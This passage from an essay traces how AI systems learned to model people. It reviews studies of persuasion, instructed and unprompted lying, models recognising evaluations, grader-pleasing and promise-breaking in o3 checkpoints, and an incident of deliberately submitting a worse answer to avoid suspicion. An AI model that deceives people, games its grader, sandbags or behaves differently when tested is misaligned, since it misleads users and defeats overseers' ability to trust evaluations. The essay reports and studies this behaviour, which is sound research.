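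These effects mostly faded as most people drifted back to their earlier views. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. The AI's remaining 1.9 points could still matter in a close election.

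### Where the advantage comes from

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while elite debaters averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore slowed the AI to the debaters' pace and shortened its messages to their length, and its lead over the coached debaters vanished.

The researchers think the longer messages worked because they contained more facts. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. But a correlation across 13 averages can have other causes, and the restriction changed speed, length and number of claims together, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the claims. Listeners' ratings do fit the explanation. Restricting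 the AI lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each, but lowered their sense that it understood them by only about 7.

An earlier, larger experiment tested the role of information more directly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models talk to 76,977 people in Britain about 707 political issues, and instructed the models to use different strategies. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for just telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Two strategies that depend on insight into the listener did worse than this basic instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of values the listener already holds, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's own experiences.

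The researchers also gave some models information about the person they were talking to, including what the person thought at the start and why. In some versions, they trained the models with details such as age, gender and party as well. This personalization added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1. If models persuaded people mainly by using a detailed picture of the individual, this information should have helped much more.

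A sceptic about AI's models of humans can take this as good evidence that AI persuades through knowledge and fluency. Someone who can instantly recall twelve relevant statistics about rail fares doesn't need to know much about the commuter they are talking to. People don't seem to gain much from insight into their partner in this setting either. In the debater study, human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or careful listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the others.

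There are two reasons to be cautious about this conclusion. First, a model can already learn a good deal from the listener's replies, so information supplied in advance may add little even if the model adapts to each listener. Second, one of the most effective methods in the 2025 experiment used a kind of human model. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a program on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one that the program rated highest. For open models, this raised the effect by 2.32 points. The selected replies added only about 1.15 factual claims per conversation. In the comparison of strategies, each extra claim went with a gain of 0.30 points, so the added claims would explain about a seventh of the increase. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that the program had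 learned something about what persuades people besides the number of facts. It had learned mostly about listeners in general, and language models also did best at predicting people in general in the forecasting experiments.

In the 2025 study, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was also less accurate when told to use information: 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims didn't seem to be what made it persuasive, since telling another model to make things up did not make that model more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both this study and the conspiracy experiment, told Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies aren't more compelling than truth.

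### Persuading people without finding out what they think

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, designed a game that a persuader could not win just by providing lots of information. The persuader wants a listener to choose proposal A from three proposals on a topic such as AI policy. The persuader knows all the facts about the proposals, but the listener knows only some of them. The listener will switch to A if the persuader reveals two particular facts, but will prefer B if the persuader reveals everything.

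In one condition the persuader could see what the listener knew and wanted. In the other this was hidden, so the persuader had to ask. At first the listener was a simple program that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and always picked the best proposal given what it knew. Then Moore and colleagues replaced it with people who had been told what to want, and finally with people who followed their own preferences. The persuaders were people and o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. The table shows how often each got its way:

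| Listener | o3, listener's mind hidden | People, hidden | o3, listener's mind shown | People, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| Person playing a role | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| Person with own views | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

Against the program, o3 did very well when it already knew about the listener but failed when it had to find this out for itself. It then succeeded 6% of the time, no better than revealing facts at random, which would have worked up to about 10% of the time. It asked 4.7 questions and revealed 5.3 facts per game, while people asked 6.1 questions and revealed only 2.5 facts.

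The failure hardly mattered with human listeners. When people played the role, o3 asked fewer than one question every two games and still succeeded in half of the games. The listeners volunteered what they wanted to know, and when two proposals looked equally good to them, they could pick the one the persuader preferred. The program never did either. Moore and colleagues conclude that a model can persuade effectively without working out what is in the listener's mind.

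That conclusion seems right for o3, but the experiment doesn't identify what o3 lacked. It could have been insight into minds or the ability to plan several steps ahead, as Moore and colleagues acknowledge. A listener who never volunteers anything is also an unusual partner for a model that learned from ordinary conversation. The results with human listeners come from small groups after many exclusions, and the 94% is based on only 18 games.

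### Changing beliefs by action

People also influence each other's beliefs without saying anything. A parent who hides presents in the wardrobe while the children are at school keeps them believing that it is empty. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) turns the Sally and Anne story into a test of this kind. The model has to make Sally look in the wrong place, rather than predict where she will look. It controls what each character sees by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms, and everyone must end up with the required beliefs. Some goals involve beliefs about beliefs, and some require several characters to believe different things at once.

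The test has 600 tasks, in settings that include a hospital and a wedding reception. GPT-5 completed about 80% of them and was the only one of six models to do better than the 40 people who took part. Newer models did much better on the 440 tasks that involved a false belief. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 2024, completed none of these, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, completed 48% and GPT-5 completed 80%.

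Slater and colleagues also turned each task into a set of questions about what the characters would believe. On the false-belief tasks, Sonnet 4.5 answered every question correctly in 81% of cases but could bring about the same beliefs in only 48%, again showing the gap between literal and functional theory of mind. For GPT-5 the figures were 77% and 80%, so the gap had closed in this test.

The test is simple, since the characters go wherever the model sends them and never wonder why. GPT-5's score also varied more across settings than people's did, although the tasks had the same structure, so it may have relied partly on associations with hotels or hospitals. And the model has all the information from the start, as o3 did when Moore and colleagues gave it the listener's mental state, so neither result measures how well a model can discover what a person is keeping to themselves. But the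 test does require more than fluency. GPT-5 had to work out what each character would see and what they would conclude from it, which it could not do from facts about hotels alone.

### Altman's forecast

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted nearly the opposite of what Frey and Osborne had. He expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion "well before it is superhuman at general ..." (Lee, 2023, *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*). This was bold at the time, because the best evidence that models could out-argue even ordinary people came later.

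Whether he was right depends on what "superhuman" means. It could mean persuading better than the best human experts under the same conditions, or it could mean talking people into things that no human could, such as giving a stranger their life savings after one conversation. Many people take the word in the second, much stronger sense, and none of these experiments shows anything close to that. The effects are changes of 10 or 15 points on a scale, or about 20 pence out of a pound, and they mostly fade.

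In the weaker sense, the case is strong for one kind of persuasion. In text conversations between strangers about public policy, the AI beat world champions on topics the champions had chosen, after paid preparation and coaching. Its lead disappears at human speed, but that isn't much of an objection, since we still consider a chess program better than a grandmaster even though it would lose if it had to think as slowly as one.

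A stronger objection is that the experiment's rules may have held people back. The human persuaders couldn't paste in text, a rule meant to keep them from using AI, and they couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A professional who could paste from a file of prepared answers might have narrowed the gap. Hackenburg and colleagues also did not test salespeople, negotiators or politicians, and they point out that people may do better face to face, or when the listener already knows and trusts them. Persuading a frightened patient to have an operation, as a doctor might, is quite different from arguing with a stranger about rail fares.

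AI has reached superhuman persuasion in text-based argument with willing strangers, but nobody has shown that it is superhuman at persuasion in general. Within that limit, the order Altman predicted has held, since AI isn't yet superhuman at everything. We won't know how far ahead persuasion came until general superhuman intelligence arrives. By October 2025, Altman was more worried about AI persuading people by accident than about an intentional takeover, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). A chatbot that talks to hundreds of millions of people could shift opinion without anyone planning it.

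### What the laboratories do about persuasion

The leading laboratories publish frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for, but they disagree about whether to include persuasion. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that act autonomously. A revision in April 2025 dropped persuasion from the list and left it to the company's rules about how its models behave and how customers may use them. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, to cover models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes situations.

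Part of the difficulty is that persuasion is often good. In the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*, Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind gives the example of persuading people to eat better, and says her teams are always working on more robust tests. A laboratory can't sensibly refuse to build a model that makes good arguments in the way it can reasonably refuse to build one that helps make nerve gas.

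Both companies made these decisions before the experiments with elite debaters, which began in October 2025. A framework for a laboratory's most advanced models also leaves out cheaper models that can persuade people. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues took a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, and had their program choose its replies. This raised its effect from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the GPT-4o version OpenAI had released the previous August.

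## Deception: expected only from very capable systems

An AI can fool its supervisors only if it knows what they believe, what they check and what would make them suspicious. People who expected AI to learn to understand humans late could therefore expect it to learn to deceive them late too. On this view, weak systems would be honest, or would lie so badly that anyone could tell. A system would learn to lie well only at about the time it became strong enough to do serious harm, so the danger would appear suddenly.

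### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known account of such a danger in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. He imagines decades in which AI becomes safer as it becomes smarter. Self-driving cars crash less often and military robots hit fewer bystanders, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a general AI in a closed environment. It behaves well, and behaves better as they make it smarter, so they let it out. The AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes "without warning or provocation" once it is strong enough, which Bostrom calls the treacherous turn.

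An AI might plan to deceive from the start, because cooperating is the best strategy while people can still switch it off. It might also begin without any pretence. Bostrom's example is an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being useful and pleasant. Later it works out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would make the sponsor happier, and it hides the idea until nobody can stop it.

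Either way, the AI conceals something from people for a period. In a note to the book, Bostrom calls the start of this period the "conception of deception", the moment when the AI realises that it should hide its thoughts. Some early readers found this encouraging, because an AI that has only just had the idea will probably carry it out badly, so there should be a stage in which people catch it. That stage is more useful if AI learns to model people early, since people might then have years to study clumsy deception by systems that can't do much damage. If AI learns this late, it will already be powerful when it first tries to deceive people, and its deception may not stay clumsy for long.

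The legal scholar John Danaher objected that, on Bostrom's argument, no amount of good behaviour can rule out treachery, because a treacherous AI may behave just like a safe one. He compared this to sceptical theism, the view that apparently pointless suffering is no evidence against God, because God may have reasons that people can't see. The comparison holds only if the AI never makes a mistake that reveals its deception, and an AI that goes through a clumsy stage does make such mistakes.

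### An AI that plays to its evaluators

In 2022 Ajeya Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, described how ordinary training might produce deception. She imagined a company training a system called Alex on a wide range of difficult tasks, with people rating its work, until it could do scientific research by itself. She argued that a system trained in this way would probably come to understand how it was trained and also the psychology of the people who designed it, and she called this understanding situational awareness. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

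1. Training makes whatever behaviour people rate highly more common.
2. People make systematic mistakes, so they sometimes rate a deceitful action above an honest one.
3. Alex understands people and its own training well enough to recognise these occasions.
4. Training therefore pushes Alex to deceive people on these occasions and to look trustworthy the rest of the time.

Cotra calls this "playing the training game". She concluded that AI would more likely than not take over if companies raced ahead, the training method kept working on harder tasks, and nobody took more than basic precautions. She said she made the assumptions about racing and precautions to get a clear picture of the risk, not because she believed them.

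In Cotra's story, training rewards the deceit, whereas Bostrom's scheming AI has its own reasons for it. Her story also doesn't require the ability to model humans to come late, since Alex learns it along with its other abilities. But Alex is already powerful enough for its copies to defeat humanity, so the story leaves open whether much weaker systems would play the training game too. That depends on how soon a system knows enough about its evaluators to tell when deceit will be rewarded.

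### What a deceiver has to understand

A system can cause a false belief without modeling humans. *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2023) cites a robot arm that was supposed to learn to grasp a ball but instead learned to put its hand between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. A system can learn a trick like this by trial and error, without representing what an onlooker thinks, as long as the trick earns a reward.

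Deceiving on instruction takes more understanding, unless the instruction says what lie to tell. Suppose someone tells you to keep a burglar away from the jewels. You have to work out what he will believe if you point to the kitchen, and where he will go as a result. This is the false-belief task in reverse, because you start with where you want him to go and look for a false belief that will send him there.

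To deceive unprompted, for a goal of its own, a system needs the same understanding of the burglar. It must also have the goal, notice that a false belief would serve that goal, and be inclined to act on this. So a system that can lie well when told to already knows enough about people to lie unprompted, at least in similar situations. Whether it does so depends on its goals and training. The older argument gave a reason to expect skilful lies late, but not to expect a delay between the first skilful lies on request and the first unprompted ones.

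### From Diplomacy to burglars

In 2022 Meta's program Cicero reached a human level at Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances. It combined a language model with strategic planning, and Hagendorff lists it among the few known cases of AI deception at the time, because its winning strategies led it to deceive players it was cooperating with. But the game gave Cicero its goal, and the rules allow players to betray their allies. Poker programs had already misled people within the rules of a game by bluffing, as Shkolnikov (2026) notes in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, but Cicero was new in doing so through negotiation in ordinary language.

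Hagendorff tested language models more directly in July 2023. In one of his stories, a burglar asks you which of two rooms holds an expensive object, and you want to stop him from stealing it. In a harder version, a friend has told you that the burglar knows you plan to trick him. Now you have to point to the right room, because he will go to the other one. Hagendorff also asked the models simply to predict where a visitor would look, with and without such a warning. He wrote the stories himself so that no model could have memorised them, and used 120 variants of each. With two options, guessing scores 50%:

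| Task | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Predict where a trusting visitor will look | 99% | 99% |
| Mislead a trusting burglar | 90% | 98% |
| Predict where a forewarned visitor will look | 86% | 95% |
| Mislead a forewarned burglar | 6% | 12% |
| The same, after an instruction to think step by step | 3% | 70% |

The older GPT-3 model text-davinci-003 did only a little better than chance at the simple lie. GPT-4, which few if any people thought capable of a takeover, was almost perfect at it.

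GPT-4 could nearly always say where a forewarned visitor would look, but it seldom used this ability to fool a forewarned burglar. This is another example of the gap between literal and functional theory of mind. GPT-4's 12% success rate is too low to come from guessing. It mostly pointed to the wrong room, which would have fooled a burglar who trusted it. Thinking step by step helped it a lot, although it still sometimes lost track of which object was in which room.

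Shkolnikov rightly objects that the models are told who knows what and given a goal that only deception can achieve, so the experiment tests whether they can deceive on instruction. Hagendorff didn't claim to measure how inclined they were to deceive. When he removed the burglar from the stories and left only a visitor who wanted to see the object, the two models still misled the visitor 17% of the time on average, which Hagendorff took as a sign of slight misalignment. But GPT-4 pointed a visitor to the wrong room only 0.4% of the time and put a label on the wrong box 23% of the time, so some of the misleading answers probably came from confusion about the label.

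### Lying without being told to

In an early study of unprompted deception, researchers had GPT-4 play an investment manager under pressure to make money. A colleague gave it an illegal insider tip. Sometimes it traded on the tip and then hid this from its supervisor, though nobody had told it to lie.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, are sceptical of such results. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), they compare this research to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. Those attempts seemed to succeed until one of the researchers, Herb Terrace, reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

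Summerfield and colleagues give several examples of similar problems in AI research. According to a famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker online to solve a test meant to keep out bots, and told him it was blind. People who retell the story often leave out that a researcher suggested hiring the worker and did the browsing. In another study, a model blackmailed an employee in a scenario that ruled out other ways to reach its goal. They also suspect that some frightening results come from conflicting instructions. A model told to recommend one dessert but given information that another is better may waver between them, which nobody would call a threat to humanity. They don't deny that AI might scheme, but they want studies to use control conditions and report how often the behavior occurs instead of relying on anecdotes.

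*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) supplies both. Its researchers had 18 models act as customer-service agents in 112 cases, such as a customer who wants a refund. They first asked each model, with no customer or incentive present, what the customer was entitled to. To avoid counting ignorance as lying, they counted lies only in cases where the customer was owed something and the model had shown that it knew this. In one condition, they told the model privately that the company would prefer to deny the claim, but didn't tell it to lie. In another, they told it to deny the claim and give a false explanation. A control condition without either pressure showed how often models make false claims anyway.

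The models lied in about a quarter of cases with the incentive alone and in about 69% when told to lie, but they differed enormously. These are the rates for some of them with a customer who started out distrustful:

| Model | Incentive only | Told to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53% | 86% |

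The small Llama model from 2024 lied about as often as DeepSeek's much newer and larger one, so unprompted lying is not limited to very capable systems, contrary to what the older argument led people to expect. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 surely know enough about customers to lie to them, so their lying rates were zero because they were not inclined to lie in this setting.

Many of the lies were clumsy. Among the 11 models that lied most readily, distrustful customers caught 72% of the lies told under incentive alone, and trusting customers caught 32%. The customer was an AI program that could look up the company's policy, so real people might catch more or fewer. The scenario gave the models the goal of saving the company money, so their choice to lie for it isn't evidence that they had aims of their own.

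Some other reports of spontaneous lying are harder to interpret. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), AI agents in a game about sustainability announced what they would do on the next turn. 44% of the announcements were false even when the rules didn't permit lying, and 65% were false when they did. Shkolnikov describes a machine that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and doesn't admit it, though it isn't trying to mislead anyone. An agent whose announcements had little connection with its later choices would also seem to lie constantly. Permission did double one kind of false announcement, in which an agent names one target and attacks another, from 17% to 34%. Inconsistency alone doesn't explain that increase, but it might explain much of the original 44%.

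Early experiments gave models a goal that made deception useful. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) describes newer work in which agents misreport the results of ordinary tasks to their users, with no instruction or incentive to do so. These findings are less open to the complaint about contrived scenarios than an experiment with an invented insider tip. But a false report may still be a mistake, and telling the two apart requires checking what the agent knew.

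### Recognising a test

An AI that wanted to look good to its overseers would benefit from knowing when they were testing it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of chats and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them to tell the two apart. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session, so guessing gives 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families scored higher than its predecessors. A similar study by Needham and colleagues (2025) found scores of up to 83% overall and 95% on records of models working as agents.

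Part of this is sensitivity to style. Every model rated sessions written by Claude as more lifelike than others. Among real sessions, the model that wrote the session accounted for about 11% of the variation in ratings. Li and colleagues partly corrected for this.

Summerfield and colleagues fairly object that sorting other people's transcripts isn't the same as knowing that one is being tested. A program can sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes without detecting whether its own computer is indoors. But Li and colleagues report that, during their own tests, models also raise the possibility that they are being tested. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 the rate rose from 20% to 80% over the course of training. Several teams have also changed models' safety-related behaviour by altering the internal signals linked to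 recognising a test, so recognition can affect what a model does, at least in some cases.

An AI system may need little insight into people to spot a test, because tests have a recognisable style, but to behave better in response, it needs some idea of what the testers hope to see.

### Siding with the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) came closer than any earlier work to testing Cotra's mechanism. The researchers work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. In reinforcement learning, a program called a grader scores the model's answers. Developers build the grader to reward what they intend, so a model that aims for a high score usually behaves exactly like one that aims to do what the developers intend. To tell the two apart, the researchers made models believe that the grader rewarded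 something different from what the developers wanted.

The researchers could have stated the claim in the prompt, but a model might not treat it as true, or might treat it as a test. When they tried something similar with GPT-5.5, it treated the conflict as a test and sided with the user. So they trained the models on thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers in which the claim was true. The documents described only what each party wanted and never showed an AI acting on it, so a model couldn't copy the behaviour from them.

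They began with harmless matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. One copy of a model learned that the grader preferred double marks and OpenAI's leaders preferred single ones, and another copy learned the reverse. If $R$ is the share of programs written with double marks, the measure is

$$R(\text{grader: double, leaders: single})-R(\text{grader: single, leaders: double}).$$

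A model that always follows the grader scores 1, one that always follows the leaders scores −1, and one that ignores both scores 0. For the main comparison, the researchers converted each rate to log-odds, $\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$, before subtracting, because a rate near 0 or 1 has little room to move. They needed the grader and the leaders to conflict because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that everyone else likes it too, and might then follow the grader to please its users.

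To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. The method nearly always identified whom each version had learned to please, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. They think its training was less effective.

They then applied the method to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, from a reinforcement-learning run meant to improve its abilities, with no safety training. Over the run, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and EU law, which served as a control. Its choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. The trend was strong on some tasks and uncertain on others.

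The most striking test was about honesty. To get a coding task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, and it could finish the task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so:

| Checkpoint | Grader wants the task finished, leaders want honesty | Grader wants honesty, leaders want the task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
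| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise about 87% of the time before reading any of the documents, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. Its behaviour changed because it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

In one transcript that the researchers chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalls that OpenAI's leaders regard any broken commitment as a serious failure. It then reasons that the grader only checks whether the code works, so it makes the promise and breaks it. The model knew what people wanted but did not care enough to do it.

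Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by changing the tests. One model's average shift towards the grader's preference on a matter of style was 86 points, compared with 33 before the training. The other's was 15 points, compared with 2. The invented documents never mentioned cheating, so the models had apparently learned a broader habit of pleasing the grader.

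The o3 results come from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks. The checkpoints tested had no safety training, so the rates don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. Training on false documents might also have changed the models in unintended ways, though that wouldn't easily explain why the grader's influence grew so much during the run.

The study supports Cotra's claim that training can push a model towards pleasing whatever scores it, against its developers' wishes. It doesn't fully test her claim about human psychology, because the grader was a program, and predicting what a program will accept may take little understanding of people. Højmark and colleagues cite an incident from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos that fits that claim better. The model had gained access to the correct answers without permission, and it deliberately submitted a worse solution because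 a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". To do this, it had to anticipate what a person would conclude. But this is a single incident, so Summerfield's warning about anecdotes applies.

### What early deception changes

The older argument wrongly expected weak systems to be honest, though it was partly right that they would be clumsy. By 2023, models could tell a simple lie on request. Since then, researchers have found models lying to benefit a company and to satisfy a grader, and none of these systems was close to being able to take over the world. The kind of deception Bostrom described can evidently appear long before an AI could overpower people.

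This helps research. A model that writes out its plan to break a promise is much easier to study than one that hides it, and an experiment like the one on o3 is possible only because some models already show the behaviour. Developers can also measure whether a change in training makes deception more or less common while the harm from a failure is still tolerable.

But it may be hard to tell when the clumsy stage has ended. Cotra warned that punishing an AI for an attempt that people catch may teach it to be more patient instead of more honest. A fall in the number of lies caught could therefore mean that models have become more honest or better at lying. In the customer-service test, the researchers could check every claim against a written record, so a zero there probably means the model told almost no lies. But it can't show what the model would have done if it had been sure that nobody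 was testing it.

Good behaviour in tests also became weaker evidence of safety sooner than people expected. Suppose, for illustration, that a safe model passes a certain test 99% of the time, while an unsafe model passes 30% of the time if it can't recognise the test and 90% if it can. If safe and unsafe models were equally likely beforehand, a pass raises the probability that the model is safe from 50% to 77% when unsafe models can't recognise the test, but only to 52% when they can. On the older view, this problem would have arisen only with very capable systems, but it already applies, to some degree, to models that people use every day.

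Danaher's worry that no evidence could ever count against an AI being treacherous is less serious now, because researchers can test a model's good behaviour by changing what it believes about its overseers and seeing whether the behaviour continues. Højmark and colleagues doubt that their own method will keep working, since a more capable model might notice that someone has altered its beliefs.

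## The order of arrival at each level of skill

GPT-4 could tell a simple lie on request in 2023. Whether that was early depends on what else AI could do by then, and how well. One plausible guess is that AI matched the average adult at understanding people early, and then surpassed experts for the first time in 2026, in mathematics. This guess can be checked against the dates in the table. Each date is the year the tested system came out or the result was announced, and other systems may have reached the same level earlier without being tested.

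| Ability | Average adult | Expert | Beyond the best experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-belief reasoning | 2023: GPT-4 matched people on standard stories | No agreed test | No agreed test |
| Conversation that passes as human | 2025: GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute Turing test | No agreed test | No agreed test |
| Forecasting survey experiments | 2023: GPT-4 | 2023: GPT-4 did about as well as pooled experts | Not reached by GPT-4 |
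| Persuasion | 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat paid amateurs | 2026: AI beat professional canvassers | 2026, in text only: AI beat champion debaters |
| Competition mathematics | 2022: 50% on the MATH test | 2025: gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Probably 2026, judging by the research results |
| Research mathematics | 2025: 13% on FrontierMath Tier 4 | May 2026: unit distance conjecture | Autumn 2026: hundreds of open problems, then the Riemann hypothesis |
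| Software engineering | 2021: simple sorting programs | 2026: programs for research calculations | No agreed test |
| Theoretical physics | 2025: some university problems | October 2026: 49 of 50 research calculations | Not reached for research as a whole |
| Household robotics | Not reached: 56% of trials in unfamiliar homes | Not reached | Not reached |

### Compared with the average adult

Going by the dates alone, machines learned to program and to do competition mathematics before they understood people, but they needed little skill to surpass most adults at either of the first two. Most adults can't program at all, and few could solve half of a set of competition problems.

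A fairer comparison uses technical skills that nearly every adult has, such as multiplication. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls people mocking the best models a few years ago because they couldn't multiply numbers consistently. The research behind the mockery dates from 2023, the same year GPT-4 matched people on false-belief stories. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger thezvi also recalls that mathematics was "strangely hard" for language models.

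Housework is another skill that most adults have. In September 2026 the company Figure published a test of its humanoid robots in 30 homes that they had never entered. The robots had to tidy a living room, fold towels and make a bed, all of which they had practised elsewhere. They completed 56% of trials (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). An adult would complete nearly all of them. 1X, a rival, is selling a home robot whose owners can book a remote human expert to supervise the harder chores.

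So the first half of the guess holds up against arithmetic and housework. It fails only against skills that most adults never had.

Conversation was the last of the social abilities to arrive. In a 2025 Turing test run by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges took GPT-4.5 for the person 73% of the time. They chose it more often than the real people, but that doesn't make it better than people at being human, so it's hard to see what a higher level of this skill would be.

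### Compared with experts

In 2023, GPT-4 had already reached this level at forecasting the results of survey experiments, while no model was close to it in mathematics. This is a narrow kind of prediction, but the result is evidence against the idea that AI's social abilities stayed at the level of the average adult while its technical abilities advanced.

Competition mathematics came next. It has no professionals, so the best competitors count as its experts. In mid-2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind earned gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students.

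Research mathematics followed within a year. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing the problems posed by Paul Erdős, had criticised people for using that list to measure AI, because many of the problems AI had solved were merely obscure. But the unit distance conjecture was famous, and many papers had been written about it. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, calls the conjecture's solution and two others a "watershed moment".

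Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard math problems collected by the research group Epoch AI, rose at about the same time. GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38%, according to its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave that model's score as 98%, which leaves the test almost no room to measure further improvement.

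Two things could make these scores misleading. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to 28 of the original 48 problems. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the problems OpenAI had never seen and only 25% of the others, so leaked problems don't explain its score. Some of the problems were also faulty. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of them and removed 7, according to the changelog of its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). If the old version marked correct answers wrong on all 19, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 60%. Some of the jump from 38% to 98% may come from better marking, but certainly not all of it.

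AI's ability in physics changed just as quickly. In February 2025, *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (Chung, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 57 new problems, from undergraduate to research level, and most of the research-level ones were still too hard for them. Twenty months later, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems, on subjects from fluid flow to black holes, by asking specialists for the hardest they could think of that had a definite answer.

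Many of the problems adapt a published calculation. One is to find the four-dimensional equivalent of a calculation about a kind of five-dimensional black hole. A co-author of the original paper needed about a day for it, and Chandra and colleagues estimate that other experts would have needed several. GPT-6 Astra, working alone with web search and the ability to run programs, got 49 of the 50 problems right at an average cost of $2.33. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46. Several of Astra's answers looked wrong until the specialists found mistakes in their own solutions. No model solved the problem that Astra missed, which was to find an equation that would produce a given curve.

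These were problems with known methods, of the kind a supervisor might give a new graduate student. Chandra and colleagues think that some models may already calculate better than the best researchers, but calculation comes late in a physicist's work, after somebody has built a theory and found a question worth asking. In their experience, though they haven't measured it, agents asked to invent problems dwell on details that people find uninteresting. If they're right, AI's weakness here is partly a lack of understanding of people, because an interesting problem is partly one that other physicists would care about.

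Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PHYRD*, also found more room for improvement. They changed the conditions behind published results and asked five models to work out the consequences. Without outside sources, the models got between 19% and 74% of these problems completely right. Most did better with tools, but they still made conceptual errors and left out steps of the argument.

### Compared with the best experts

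Open problems in mathematics, which nobody has solved, are a convenient test of whether a machine can do what no human has done. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), 63% of the 372 are full solutions, which is about 6% of all the problems the model tried. Most of the results are general proofs, and only 21% are counterexamples, which a machine might find by searching through cases.

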